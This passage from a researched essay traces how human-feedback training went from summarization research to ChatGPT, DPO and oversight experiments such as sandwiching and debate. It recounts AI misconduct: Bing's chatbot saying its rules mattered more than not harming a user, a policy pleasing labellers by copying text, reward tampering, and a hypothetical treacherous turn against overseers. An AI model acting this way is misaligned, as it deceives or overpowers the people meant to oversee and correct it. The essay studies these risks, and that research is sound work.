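Four of the nine people who wrote the 2020 summarization paper, Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The ChatGPT announcement thanks three of the nine: Ouyang, Lowe and Chelsea Voss. The InstructGPT acknowledgements list Daniel Ziegler, first author of the 2019 paper, among the contributors to the infrastructure for training and deploying the models. Some of the software that Irving's team had built probably passed into the later projects, but the acknowledgements do not identify which code the product teams reused.

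Staff also took what they knew to other companies. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2017 and 2020 papers, later co-founded Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, had moved there by the time it appeared. Anthropic published its own work on training from human preferences in 2022. Given the shared staff, its methods probably drew partly on OpenAI's early projects. It is harder to say how much came from summarization in particular, since Amodei had also worked on the games.

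The InstructGPT team said it followed the summarization team's 2020 labelling practices. It hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and through Scale AI, both of which the summarization team had used, and kept the group small so that the researchers could talk with the labellers often. The screening test still checked applicants' agreement with the researchers, but it also measured how well they recognised and responded to sensitive material, which mattered more for a general assistant than for summaries of filtered Reddit posts.

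The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that researchers in the summarization project had agreed at about the same rate. Agreement is weak evidence of good judgement, though, because labellers who share a shortcut also agree, as the 2019 labellers apparently did. A better check used labellers who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers. The models are therefore unlikely to have merely learned the habits of 40 people, although a second group from the same agencies could still share some of those habits.

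### The Reddit posts as a benchmark

Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, their evaluation data and code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. Other researchers could then test new ways of training on preferences without hiring labellers, and the task became known as TL;DR, after its dataset.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues used it to test Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, print the quantity that DPO minimizes, which for one comparison is

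−log σ(β log[π(y_c|x) / π_SFT(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x) / π_SFT(y_r|x)])

where y_c is the summary the labeller chose and y_r the one she rejected. This is the loss that trains a reward model, with each score replaced by β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has become to write that summary. For example, suppose β is 0.5 and training has made the chosen summary four times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The gap between the two scores is 0.5 × (log 4 − log ½), or about 1.04, which corresponds to a 74% chance that a person prefers the chosen summary. In effect, the policy is its own reward model.

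*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reproduces the DPO paper's description of its summarization test. Each method summarized TL;DR posts, and its win rate was how often a judge preferred its summary to the reference summary. DPO dropped much of the 2020 method but kept the comparisons, the form of the loss and the evaluation task. It became one of the most widely used alternatives to PPO because PPO requires holding three or four models in memory at once.

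Huang and colleagues also produced what they called the first open reproduction of the 2020 results on how performance improves with model size. They trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and the two larger ones beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. They listed more than 20 details on which success could depend. One is that many developers use the same marker to end a text and to pad short texts to equal length. Training then ignores the end marker along with the padding, so the model may never learn to stop writing. They also found that the 2020 paper and its released code gave different formulas for setting the reward model's initial weights. They used the formula in the code, which readers of the paper alone would not have known.

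Huang and colleagues called TL;DR one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF. They chose it over general instruction following because summaries are short, which makes training quicker, and bad ones are fairly easy to recognise. These are good reasons to use it for debugging a training method, but they are almost the opposite of the reasons summarization interested oversight researchers. Most later experiments have also replaced the human judge. Huang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5 to compare summaries.

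Researchers were still using the task in 2025 and 2026:

- *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports win rates on TL;DR for a method that corrects unsatisfactory answers.
- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) trains a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on it, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI judge that compares summaries of Reddit posts.
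- *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) pairs it with a safety task, reusing the set-up of Huang and colleagues. It found that choosing the best of many outputs came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model, while PPO fell short.
- *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) replaces people's comparisons with labels from automatic measures of accuracy, and reports larger gains in accuracy than RLHF on human labels. The gains are also measured automatically, so readers might not agree.
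- *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) tests a version of DPO on it, together with Anthropic's preference data.

These papers do not show how common the task is across the field, and most of their models are small by current standards. Their scores are also hard to compare. In *Explainable reinforcement learning*, one automatic judge ranked PPO above a rival algorithm, ReMax, for one model and below it for another. GPT-4 reversed both rankings, though by less than a percentage point. Length limits differ too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model* stops summaries at 50 tokens, close to the 48-token limit used in 2020, while the study of noisy labels allows 128.

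### Preference training in current models

The use of TL;DR in research papers is weak evidence of how companies now train their products. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of models from the French company Mistral, describes one recent method. After reinforcement learning, Mistral applied an online version of DPO to match the models better to users' preferences and improve their conversation. For models that reason at length before answering, it removed the reasoning before a reward model scored the answer.

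Preference training is the last stage in this recipe, after another kind of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT had no such earlier stage, so preferences appear to play a narrower role here. One company's recipe does not show how much of the industry's training relies on human preferences. The use of a reward model does not show this either, because developers can train one on an AI system's comparisons instead of people's.

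### Summaries as a product

Summaries improved when OpenAI trained its general models on human feedback. On customers' tasks that required a model to stick to a given text, such as summarizing it, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These rates cover all such tasks, so they do not show how much summaries alone improved. OpenAI's record does not show the Reddit summarizer or the book summarizer becoming a product of its own.

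Splitting a long text, summarizing the pieces and merging the results became a common technique in software. LangChain's *Summarize Text*, a guide for developers who build on language models, describes two standard approaches. A developer can put the whole text into one prompt, or summarize each piece separately and then combine the summaries, which programmers call map-reduce. Sample code from Microsoft engineers splits a document into pieces of about 1,000 characters and passes them to LangChain's map-reduce function.

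The product versions clearly resemble the books project, but there is little evidence that they came from it. The name map-reduce comes from a much older way of dividing large computing jobs among many machines, and the developer on OpenAI's forum had already built something similar. The product versions also leave out the part of the books project that made it an oversight experiment, which was having labellers judge the pieces and training the model on their judgments. Developers prompt a finished model instead. Wu and colleagues also gave the model its earlier summaries for context, whereas the basic map-reduce approach summarizes each piece on its own.

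Longer context windows then removed the main commercial reason for splitting texts. A 100,000-word novel has about 135,000 tokens, which is far beyond the book models' limit but fits in a 200,000-token window. Codesota's *Long-Context Summarization* recommends a single call to a long-context model for most documents and splitting only those above 200,000 tokens, though it is an unsigned guide and therefore weak evidence of general practice.

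Splitting long texts is still useful in some products. Chrome for Developers' *Scale client-side summarization in small context windows* recommends summarizing summaries, repeatedly if necessary, when a text is too long for a model with a small window. *Summarizing Long Documents*, sample code for OpenAI's models, uses splitting to control the amount of detail. A model's summary of 20,000 tokens is not twice as long as its summary of 10,000, so a developer who wants a fuller summary has to request it piece by piece.

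## Weighing the spillover against the benefit

OpenAI built ChatGPT with a method that its safety researchers had developed partly on Reddit summaries. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think this makes the research a mistake. They argue that the work was commercially valuable, that it sped up AI progress, and that it taught researchers little about alignment. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a method can be worth a lot of money without bringing powerful AI much sooner, if other people were about to develop it anyway.

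Most of the numbers in this debate come from an online exchange in early 2023. Christiano had published a defence of his work on RLHF, and Oliver Habryka disputed it in the comments. Habryka runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback

Habryka argued that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed mainly because companies could not stop them from saying controversial things, and RLHF gave developers much finer control. He called RLHF approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, and could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

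Habryka was disputing Christiano's claims that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. Christiano replied that the comparisons he had seen between the supervised text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003, showed a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant for ordinary users, it was easy to access, and the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He also thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

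Other readers disagreed about ChatGPT. One thought that journalists and investors were reacting to a free and convenient chat window. Another, who had gotten unimpressive results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT plainly better at dialogue on the day it was released. A third noticed that ChatGPT stayed coherent for longer, possibly because it could take in more of the conversation, an ability unrelated to RLHF.

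Habryka was therefore wrong to call RLHF almost the only difference. But Christiano's comparison of the two API models doesn't settle the question either. One commenter guessed that supervised training and RLHF differ modestly in how often they produce good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on how well it avoids bad answers. Suppose one model gives an offensive reply once in 1,000 questions and another once in 10,000. Their average quality would be almost the same. But if 13 million people a day, about as many as visited ChatGPT daily in January 2023, each asked one question, the first model would give 13,000 offensive replies a day and the second 1,300.

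John Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. In *John Schulman* (2024), an interview for his podcast, Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought that one round of training on human-written text would not have been enough, because a model has trouble fitting even excellent human writing perfectly. He thought that several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close", but that this would have been "non-trivial".

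Schulman's account supports Christiano's view that a substitute existed. It also partly supports Habryka, because the substitute Schulman described needs people to correct the model's outputs repeatedly. Schulman said it looks more like reinforcement learning than like imitating a fixed set of good conversations.

The commercial value continued after ChatGPT. In 2024 Patel put the current GPT-4 about 100 Elo points above the original version, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the further training that follows next-word prediction. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means that people prefer the newer model about 64% of the time. Post-training includes better data and more rounds of collecting it, so only part of the gain can be credited to RLHF. A 2026 lecture, RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, describes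 ChatGPT as the point at which RLHF made models easier to use, with more direct answers, a more concise style and a product that people could use every day. This is a teacher's summary without a controlled comparison, but it shows that people who work on the method still credit it with the commercial change. There is good evidence that the work was commercially valuable, though how much of ChatGPT's value depended on RLHF is not known.

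### The Bing chatbot as a test

Shortly after the exchange began, Microsoft seemed to have accidentally run the missing experiment. In February 2023 it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot became known by its internal codename, Sydney. According to *AI #1* (2023), a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, Sydney told a user who had published its rules on Twitter that the rules were more important than not harming him.

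The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had received an early GPT-4 from OpenAI and, in a hurry to launch before Google, had only fine-tuned it on sample conversations. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a form of GPT-4. The evidence that the chatbot had little or no RLHF at launch is indirect. It repeated itself, as models without such training tend to do. A Microsoft manager described in detail how the company had made it safe, and discussed fine-tuning and filters but not reinforcement learning. When Microsoft changed the chatbot in March, another manager mentioned "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing the model without more training.

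Habryka took this as strong evidence for his side. A rich company had apparently used the next best method on a more powerful model, and he called the result "economically unviable". If Christiano were right that supervised training does nearly as well, Bing's chatbot should have been about as well behaved as ChatGPT.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect supervised training to fail in this way. A model that learns by imitating good conversations sees few examples of how to recover from a bad one. If it makes one odd remark, the conversation no longer resembles its training data, so its later remarks are likely to get odder. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own outputs, including the bad ones, and people mark those down. ChatGPT often returned to its usual manner after a strange turn, while Bing's chatbot drifted further from its own.

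Several other differences between the two chatbots could explain the result:

- **Quality of the training.** One commenter thought that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, a conversational model, did not repeat themselves in the same way, although neither had RLHF.
- **Web search.** Bing's chatbot read search results, and users deliberately planted text for it to find. Articles about its strange behaviour also became part of what it read.
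- **Long conversations.** A Microsoft manager said that the system became confused about who had said what in long chats, which would be a software fault and not a failure of supervised training.
- **Model size.** In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised the possibility that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. If so, RLHF might also have struggled with them.

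Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the chatbot with supervised training alone, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's. Microsoft instead limited the length of chats, at one point to five turns, and by March it was apparently using RLHF as well, so the bet's condition was never met. The episode shows that hurried supervised training of a strong model can produce a chatbot that embarrasses its owner. It is weak evidence about how well careful supervised training would have worked, because a fair test would have compared the two methods with the same model, search tool and effort.

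### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact, or about $5 billion, to RLHF. Christiano thought the $10 billion estimate was unreasonable until it became clear that Habryka was defining AI investment much more broadly than he was.

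For 2023, Habryka guessed that $100 billion would go to startups and new organisations and $100–400 billion would be spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, for a total of $200–500 billion. He assumed that investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this variation depends on how well products do. On those assumptions, $50–125 billion depends on product success, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8–20% of it. He thought even 40% would not be crazy for the most successful AI product so far.

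Another commenter thought these totals were far too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each new employee cost $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment and other capital, each company would have to hire about 55,000 people, when each employed 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter suggested $50 billion for all four combined. An extra $10 billion would be a 20% increase on that total, so either ChatGPT mattered far more than both men thought or the $10 billion figure was too high.

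Christiano had a different objection. If ChatGPT deserved $10 billion, he argued, then so did GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI, the decisions of Google's leaders and many other things, and the effects would add up to far more than the actual changes in investment. He later corrected part of this argument in Habryka's favour. Independent effects do not add up directly. Their squares do, because the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred separate causes could each be worth $10 billion either way, since

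100 × 10² = 100²

Once they were using the same total, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. They then disagreed about the effect of that increase. Christiano guessed that it could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if investment rose for only one year.

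He did not show his working, but a simple model gives similar figures. Suppose investment grows by a factor g each year, and ChatGPT makes it higher by a fraction s from then on. Investment then reaches every later level earlier than it otherwise would, by

52 × ln(1 + s) / ln(g) weeks

If investment triples every year, a one-off 2% rise saves 0.9 weeks and a 5% rise saves 2.3 weeks. The savings are 1.5 and 3.7 weeks if investment doubles every year, and 2.5 and 6.3 weeks if it grows by 50% a year. A one-off rise matters less when growth is faster, because investment would reach the same level sooner anyway. The model overstates the effect if progress also depends on things that more money cannot speed up, such as training researchers.

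Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had sped up AI by one to four weeks, since he thought it had contributed in other ways besides investment. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Another of Christiano's figures often gets mixed up with these because he added it to his essay long afterwards, in a footnote. There he made a wild guess that his own involvement in RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. Over four years, a 0.3% speedup is about four and a half days.

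| Who estimated it | What it measures | Time by which it brings powerful AI forward |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A rise of 2–5% in total AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under a week if it lasts one year |
| Christiano | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

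Most of the gap between the two estimates for ChatGPT comes from Habryka's assumption that the extra money would speed up AGI three to five times as much as average AI investment. He expected much of it to go directly to building AGI, and he guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications contributes a tenth as much as one spent on AGI research. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka raised his estimate further because extra investment tends to attract more, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies enormously.

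Nobody had measured any of these quantities. Habryka described his multiplier as a random guess, and Christiano said he had not thought much about his own figure for ChatGPT. Even the higher estimate is for the release of a product. If RLHF accounts for half of it, its share is 4–8 weeks, assuming nobody else would have developed RLHF. The summarization research's share is smaller still, because the 2017 games project had already demonstrated the method and the InstructGPT team adapted it to customers' requests.

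Christiano thought critics would have a stronger argument that safety researchers had done harm if they pointed to the researchers' help in training language models in the first place. This argument applies to the summarization work to some extent, since Irving's team had built software for training such models.

### Would other people have built it?

The counterfactual effect of the work depends on how soon someone else would have done it. Christiano never doubted that developers would eventually adopt RLHF, and he described the early work as bringing that adoption forward. On this view, ChatGPT's effect on investment should be measured by how many dollars it moved forward and by how many months, not as $10 billion of newly created investment.

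Christiano's main evidence was Schulman, who had specialised in reinforcement learning and who Christiano thought would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and built something equally good. Schulman's account to Patel supports the claim that he would have moved. GPT-2 had not convinced him that language models would change everything, but after GPT-3 he changed what he and his team worked on.

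Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case. He argued that Schulman also cared about safety and might not have worked on RLHF if persuaded that it would remove a commercial bottleneck. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see examples of RLHF at laboratories with no connection to Christiano's group, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

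DeepMind is the other obvious candidate for having developed the method independently. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023), a report from MIT, lists DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as prominent uses of the method. But DeepMind had co-written the 2017 paper on human feedback and had since hired Irving, so Sparrow is hardly independent either. The best evidence of independent work is the summarization and translation systems that Böhm, Kreutzer and their colleagues had trained on human ratings by 2019. Academic researchers were thus arriving at similar methods, but they had no model like GPT-3 and no product to use them in.

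Habryka also pointed to timing, saying that no unconnected laboratory had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. But a company that could sell models trained on written examples, as OpenAI had been doing since January 2021, had less reason to hurry. That would explain the delay even if RLHF was not hard to think of.

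Without the early projects, RLHF would most likely have arrived a year or two later, or developers would have made do with repeated rounds of supervised training. Neither Habryka's nor Christiano's evidence allows a very precise estimate. Habryka also complained that defenders of the research had changed their argument. He recalled that before ChatGPT they had told him RLHF probably would not happen without them, and that afterwards they said it had been inevitable. Christiano denied ever thinking that RLHF would never happen, and said that its value lay in starting the next stage of research earlier.

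If product teams would have built RLHF by 2022 anyway, the safety researchers' work on it did less harm but also brought less benefit, since it gave them only a few years' head start on the methods that build on RLHF. That head start was also less useful than Christiano had expected, because most of those methods did not work well on the models of the time.

### Slower now and faster later

Christiano doubted that avoiding RLHF would have helped, even if the critics are right that it would have slowed AI down, because of what he called an overhang. Without RLHF, models would have kept improving while people underestimated them. Eventually people would have noticed the gap between what the models could do and what they were being used for, and investment would have risen all at once, causing faster and more abrupt change after the initial delay.

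The same reasoning applies to spending. Christiano preferred that the first AI systems to transform the economy cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. A company that has spent only $1 billion on its largest model can quickly multiply its spending by ten, and the model may then improve faster than anyone can study it. A company already spending $10 billion has less room to do so. He also believed that most useful safety research would happen when researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous, because they could not observe the problems that matter before then. He estimated that these effects would cancel out most of the benefit of a delay.

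He compared avoiding useful AI research to lobbying against improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. This may work for someone who only wants lower taxes, but it increases the harm done by the taxes people still pay.

Christiano's overhang argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that RLHF made only a modest difference to products. If supervised training does nearly as well as RLHF, avoiding RLHF could not have hidden much of what models can do, so no large overhang would have built up. An effect large enough to create an overhang would also have mattered commercially, as Habryka said. A critic who accepts one of Christiano's arguments therefore does not need to answer the other.

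The value of a few weeks' delay also depends on when it happens. Christiano thought that so little work to reduce AI risk was being done each week in 2018 that losing a week then mattered little. Habryka was more worried about which companies joined the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and expected regulation to be harder once both had committed to AI. Another commenter thought it just as plausible that regulation would become easier, because large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals and because sudden advances can make the public more willing to regulate.

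### What the safety side learned

The third claim is that the work taught little about alignment, and one version of it came from inside the team. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), a commentary on Patel's interview, reports that Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's team and was then OpenAI's head of alignment, had made clear that nobody should expect the techniques of the day to work on more capable future systems. If Leike expected RLHF to fail eventually, its value for safety depends on what researchers learned from building it.

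*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023), a survey, separates problems that researchers can solve by doing RLHF better from problems that require a different approach. The first group includes mistakes labellers make because they lack time or attention. The second includes tasks that people can't evaluate well even with enough time and information. The summarization projects made most of their progress on the first group. Better labeller training dealt with carelessness in 2020, and written critiques helped people notice flaws they had overlooked in 2022. The books project came closer to the second group, but its labellers' main difficulty was a lack of time to read.

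*Compendium of problems with RLHF* collects similar technical gaps from many online discussions and explicitly does not address whether the research harmed the world. A method with serious limits can still be worth studying, and studying it can be how researchers discover those limits. For example, nobody had seen a policy please its labellers by copying whole sentences until Ziegler and colleagues trained one.

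Some people conclude that safety researchers should have left RLHF to product teams. One commenter set out the argument without fully endorsing it. AI companies will train their products on human feedback anyway, because they want the products to do what people ask. The few safety researchers should therefore work on failures that human feedback will not fix, such as a model learning to do whatever earns approval instead of what people want. Someone who replied accepted this as a rule of thumb but pointed out that safety researchers may try things that product teams would not. For example, Redwood Research, a non-profit, had tried to push its model's error rate far below what a chatbot needs.

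In mid-2022, a participant in another discussion expected plain human feedback to lead eventually to AI systems seizing power, but gave three reasons why safety researchers had worked on it. It was better than training on fully automatic rewards, and researchers wanted to move AI laboratories toward it. Debate and similar methods needed it as a foundation. Human feedback also gave later methods a realistic standard to beat. The participant still thought that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining human feedback on its own, and believed that most practitioners agreed.

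That seems the fairest judgement of the summarization work too. The first two projects, in 2019 and 2020, came early enough to affect how laboratories trained their models. Another project that made an ordinary reward model slightly more accurate would mostly have helped product teams.

### Does human feedback hide the problems?

Another criticism is that RLHF hides bad behaviour. Training removes whatever looks bad to a labeller, so the remaining faults look fine and are harder to study. Companies may also gain a false sense of security and stop looking for deeper solutions. One commenter gave the example of ChatGPT, which had learned not to give racist answers in ordinary conversation. Users easily tricked it into giving them, so it had apparently not learned why racism is wrong.

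Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF to see the original faults. They can also train a model on the judgments of a weak overseer and have stronger overseers check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. He doubted that leaving obvious faults in place would force anyone to find a deep solution, because companies would patch them in cruder ways or turn to RLHF later.

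The 2019 summaries are evidence for both the spillover and the benefit. The ratings did not reveal that the policy was copying from the source text, but the researchers could study this fault only because they had trained the policy and read its output.

Some commenters objected that RLHF is less safe than leaving a model as a plain text predictor. They argued that a text predictor stays close to the range of writing found in the real world, whereas RLHF changes it in ways nobody understands and concentrates it on imitating a purposeful assistant. Part of their evidence was that tuned models give much less varied answers. Another reader pointed out that the evidence came from text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF. Christiano thought supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the effects they described. If so, the objection applies to tuning in general and has little to do with the choice between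 RLHF and supervised examples.

### Christiano's warning about his own field

Christiano asked alignment researchers to reject "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and to justify each project by the failure it helps to prevent. He favoured work on rare but catastrophic mistakes, on getting correct answers that overseers cannot judge, and on cases where a model seems to have information that it does not report. By this standard, the gap that Saunders and colleagues found between the flaws a model could detect and those it could describe matters more than any improvement in the model's summaries.

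Christiano also wanted researchers to create small, harmless examples of the failures they fear most. One of these is the treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough to overpower its overseers. In December 2022, Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, had questioned whether such experiments would tell researchers much. He expected alignment methods that work in the laboratory to break in a more complicated environment, where models can, for example, keep knowledge outside their own networks by taking notes on the internet. Christiano agreed that RLHF does little about the risks of larger systems of that kind. But he thought researchers could almost certainly study one danger in advance, AI systems cheating to obtain reward, and measure whether their remedies worked.

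Another critic doubted that even these experiments could avoid capabilities spillover, and gave an example. A researcher trains an agent in an environment that contains the source of its reward, and the agent learns to tamper with the source. She adds a check that punishes the agent for getting close. A colleague objects that future systems will explore and gather knowledge without any obvious intention to tamper, so they also reward exploration. The agent now improves steadily and stays away from the reward source for a long time, then takes control of it within a single episode. The researchers have produced a convincing treacherous turn, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes agents more capable.

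The critic admitted that this particular result would teach developers little, since exploration rewards were already well known. Christiano answered that researchers produce a treacherous turn by giving a weak system a motive to overpower a weak overseer, which requires no new capability. In the example, the agent in the first experiment already had such a motive, and the spillover came from the exploration reward that the researchers added to make the agent more like a future system.

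## How later oversight experiments chose their tasks

After the 2022 critiques project, researchers who wanted to study how to supervise AI systems that know more than people needed tasks harder to judge than short summaries. Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had suggested in 2021 where to find such tasks.

### Between novices and experts

Cotra proposed working on tasks where an existing model already seemed to know more than some group of people. Her main example was health advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a lot of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit, but it tended to answer medical questions as a random internet user would. She wanted to know how people who understand less about illness than the model could get its best advice and tell whether they had it.

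Cotra was interested in "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic score, so not every task on which a model beats people qualifies. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, plays moves that top players might not recognise as good, but a computer can tell who won the game, and training needs only that result. Cotra saw the 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts as a step towards the research she wanted, although labellers could still evaluate the summaries.

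Cotra's plan for going further, which she called sandwiching, places the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. If the task is writing short programs, expert programmers first train a model to do it well, and people who cannot program then try to bring a model to the same standard without the experts' help. Cotra suggested doing the same with questions in economics or physics, and with translation between English and French by people who know only one of the languages. Bilingual labellers, whose cost counted against translation as a testbed, would then be needed only for the comparison.

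Cotra expected readers to find this suspiciously close to product development. She wanted researchers to choose tasks useful enough that the result could become a product with some design work, because a task of no value was probably too easy to teach them much. But she argued that a company would hire the best supervisors it could find, which isn't allowed in sandwiching. Sandwiching also doesn't involve building larger models. She estimated that AI as a whole received about a hundred times as much money as this kind of work, so a dollar spent on the work would have to attract about $100 in other investment to speed up AI by about the same proportion as it sped up the work. She thought that unlikely. If Habryka's later estimate of $5 billion for RLHF is roughly right, however, the early research on human feedback exceeded that ratio unless it cost more than $50 million.

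One commenter gave 80% odds that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carries over from one subject to another without a conceptual advance. The commenter noted that business owners have needed lawyers to write their contracts for centuries, and that owners who know the law still get better contracts. Someone replied that hardly anyone had worked on the problem for AI, so its difficulty was unknown. Another commenter thought the method was wrong for moral questions. Experts and lay people may disagree about abortion, for example, without either group being mistaken, in which case the experts' answer is not the right standard for judging the lay people's.

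### Exam questions and a five-minute limit

Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment based on sandwiching, with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. The team used multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark but which lack the fuzziness that Cotra had wanted.

Half of the experiment used MMLU, a collection of questions largely from practice exams for school pupils, students and professionals. The team expected its assistant, a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, to know more facts than the participants but to be poor at putting them together. The other half used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five. The assistant had the whole story, and participants could ask it anything.

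| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people's weighted vote, each with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than the model alone or people alone. They learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its arithmetic, and for the stories they asked it for quotations they could look up. But the results come from four people per task. The team had hired five and left one out of each group because that person did better without help than the model did. This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs supervisors who know less than the model, but it also made it harder to notice people the model did not help.

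The participants' overconfidence is a more serious worry for oversight. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, yet 19% of those answers were wrong. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it. They also saw the right answer after every question, which helped them learn how to question the model reliably, but a supervisor of a superhuman system would not get that feedback.

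### Stories the judge never sees

In the books project, labellers judged summaries of novels they had not read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) designed their experiment around the same limitation in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again used QuALITY, with science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, but their judges saw none of the text. Two copies of a model that had read it argued for different answers over three rounds, and the judge chose between them.

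The team wanted to simulate a supervisor who knows less than the system. Withholding the text from the supervisor does this without requiring a model more capable than people. The team kept only questions that every earlier reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. This left little room to dispute the right answers, whereas labellers often disagree about summaries.

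People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, and 88% of the time after reading a debate. Model judges were right 48% and 76% of the time, respectively. In consultancy, the comparison method, a single model argues for one answer, which may be the wrong one, while the judge asks questions. With this method, people were right 78% of the time and model judges 54%.

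DeepMind's 2018 research agenda had raised doubts about whether people could judge debates well when the debaters were more skilled at persuasion than they were. Khan and colleagues tested this with model judges by having each debater write several arguments and submit the one that another model found most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more. When judges heard only a single consultant, with nobody arguing the other side, they became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness gave more help to consultants defending wrong answers.

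Human judges in debates tended to be underconfident, unlike Bowman and colleagues' participants. When Khan and colleagues discarded answers that judges were less than 75% confident in, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

These results depend on a tool that checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without it, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. The pixels in the 2018 debates about handwritten digits were also guaranteed to be genuine. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate helps a judge who can rely on some of the evidence, but it provides little insight into disputes where the evidence itself is in doubt.

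The judge lacks information about the story but would understand it if she read it. A supervisor of a much more capable system might have all the information and still be unable to follow the reasoning. The models had also been trained with RLHF, which inclines them towards honesty, so the results may not hold for a model that tries to deceive.

### Bugs planted in code

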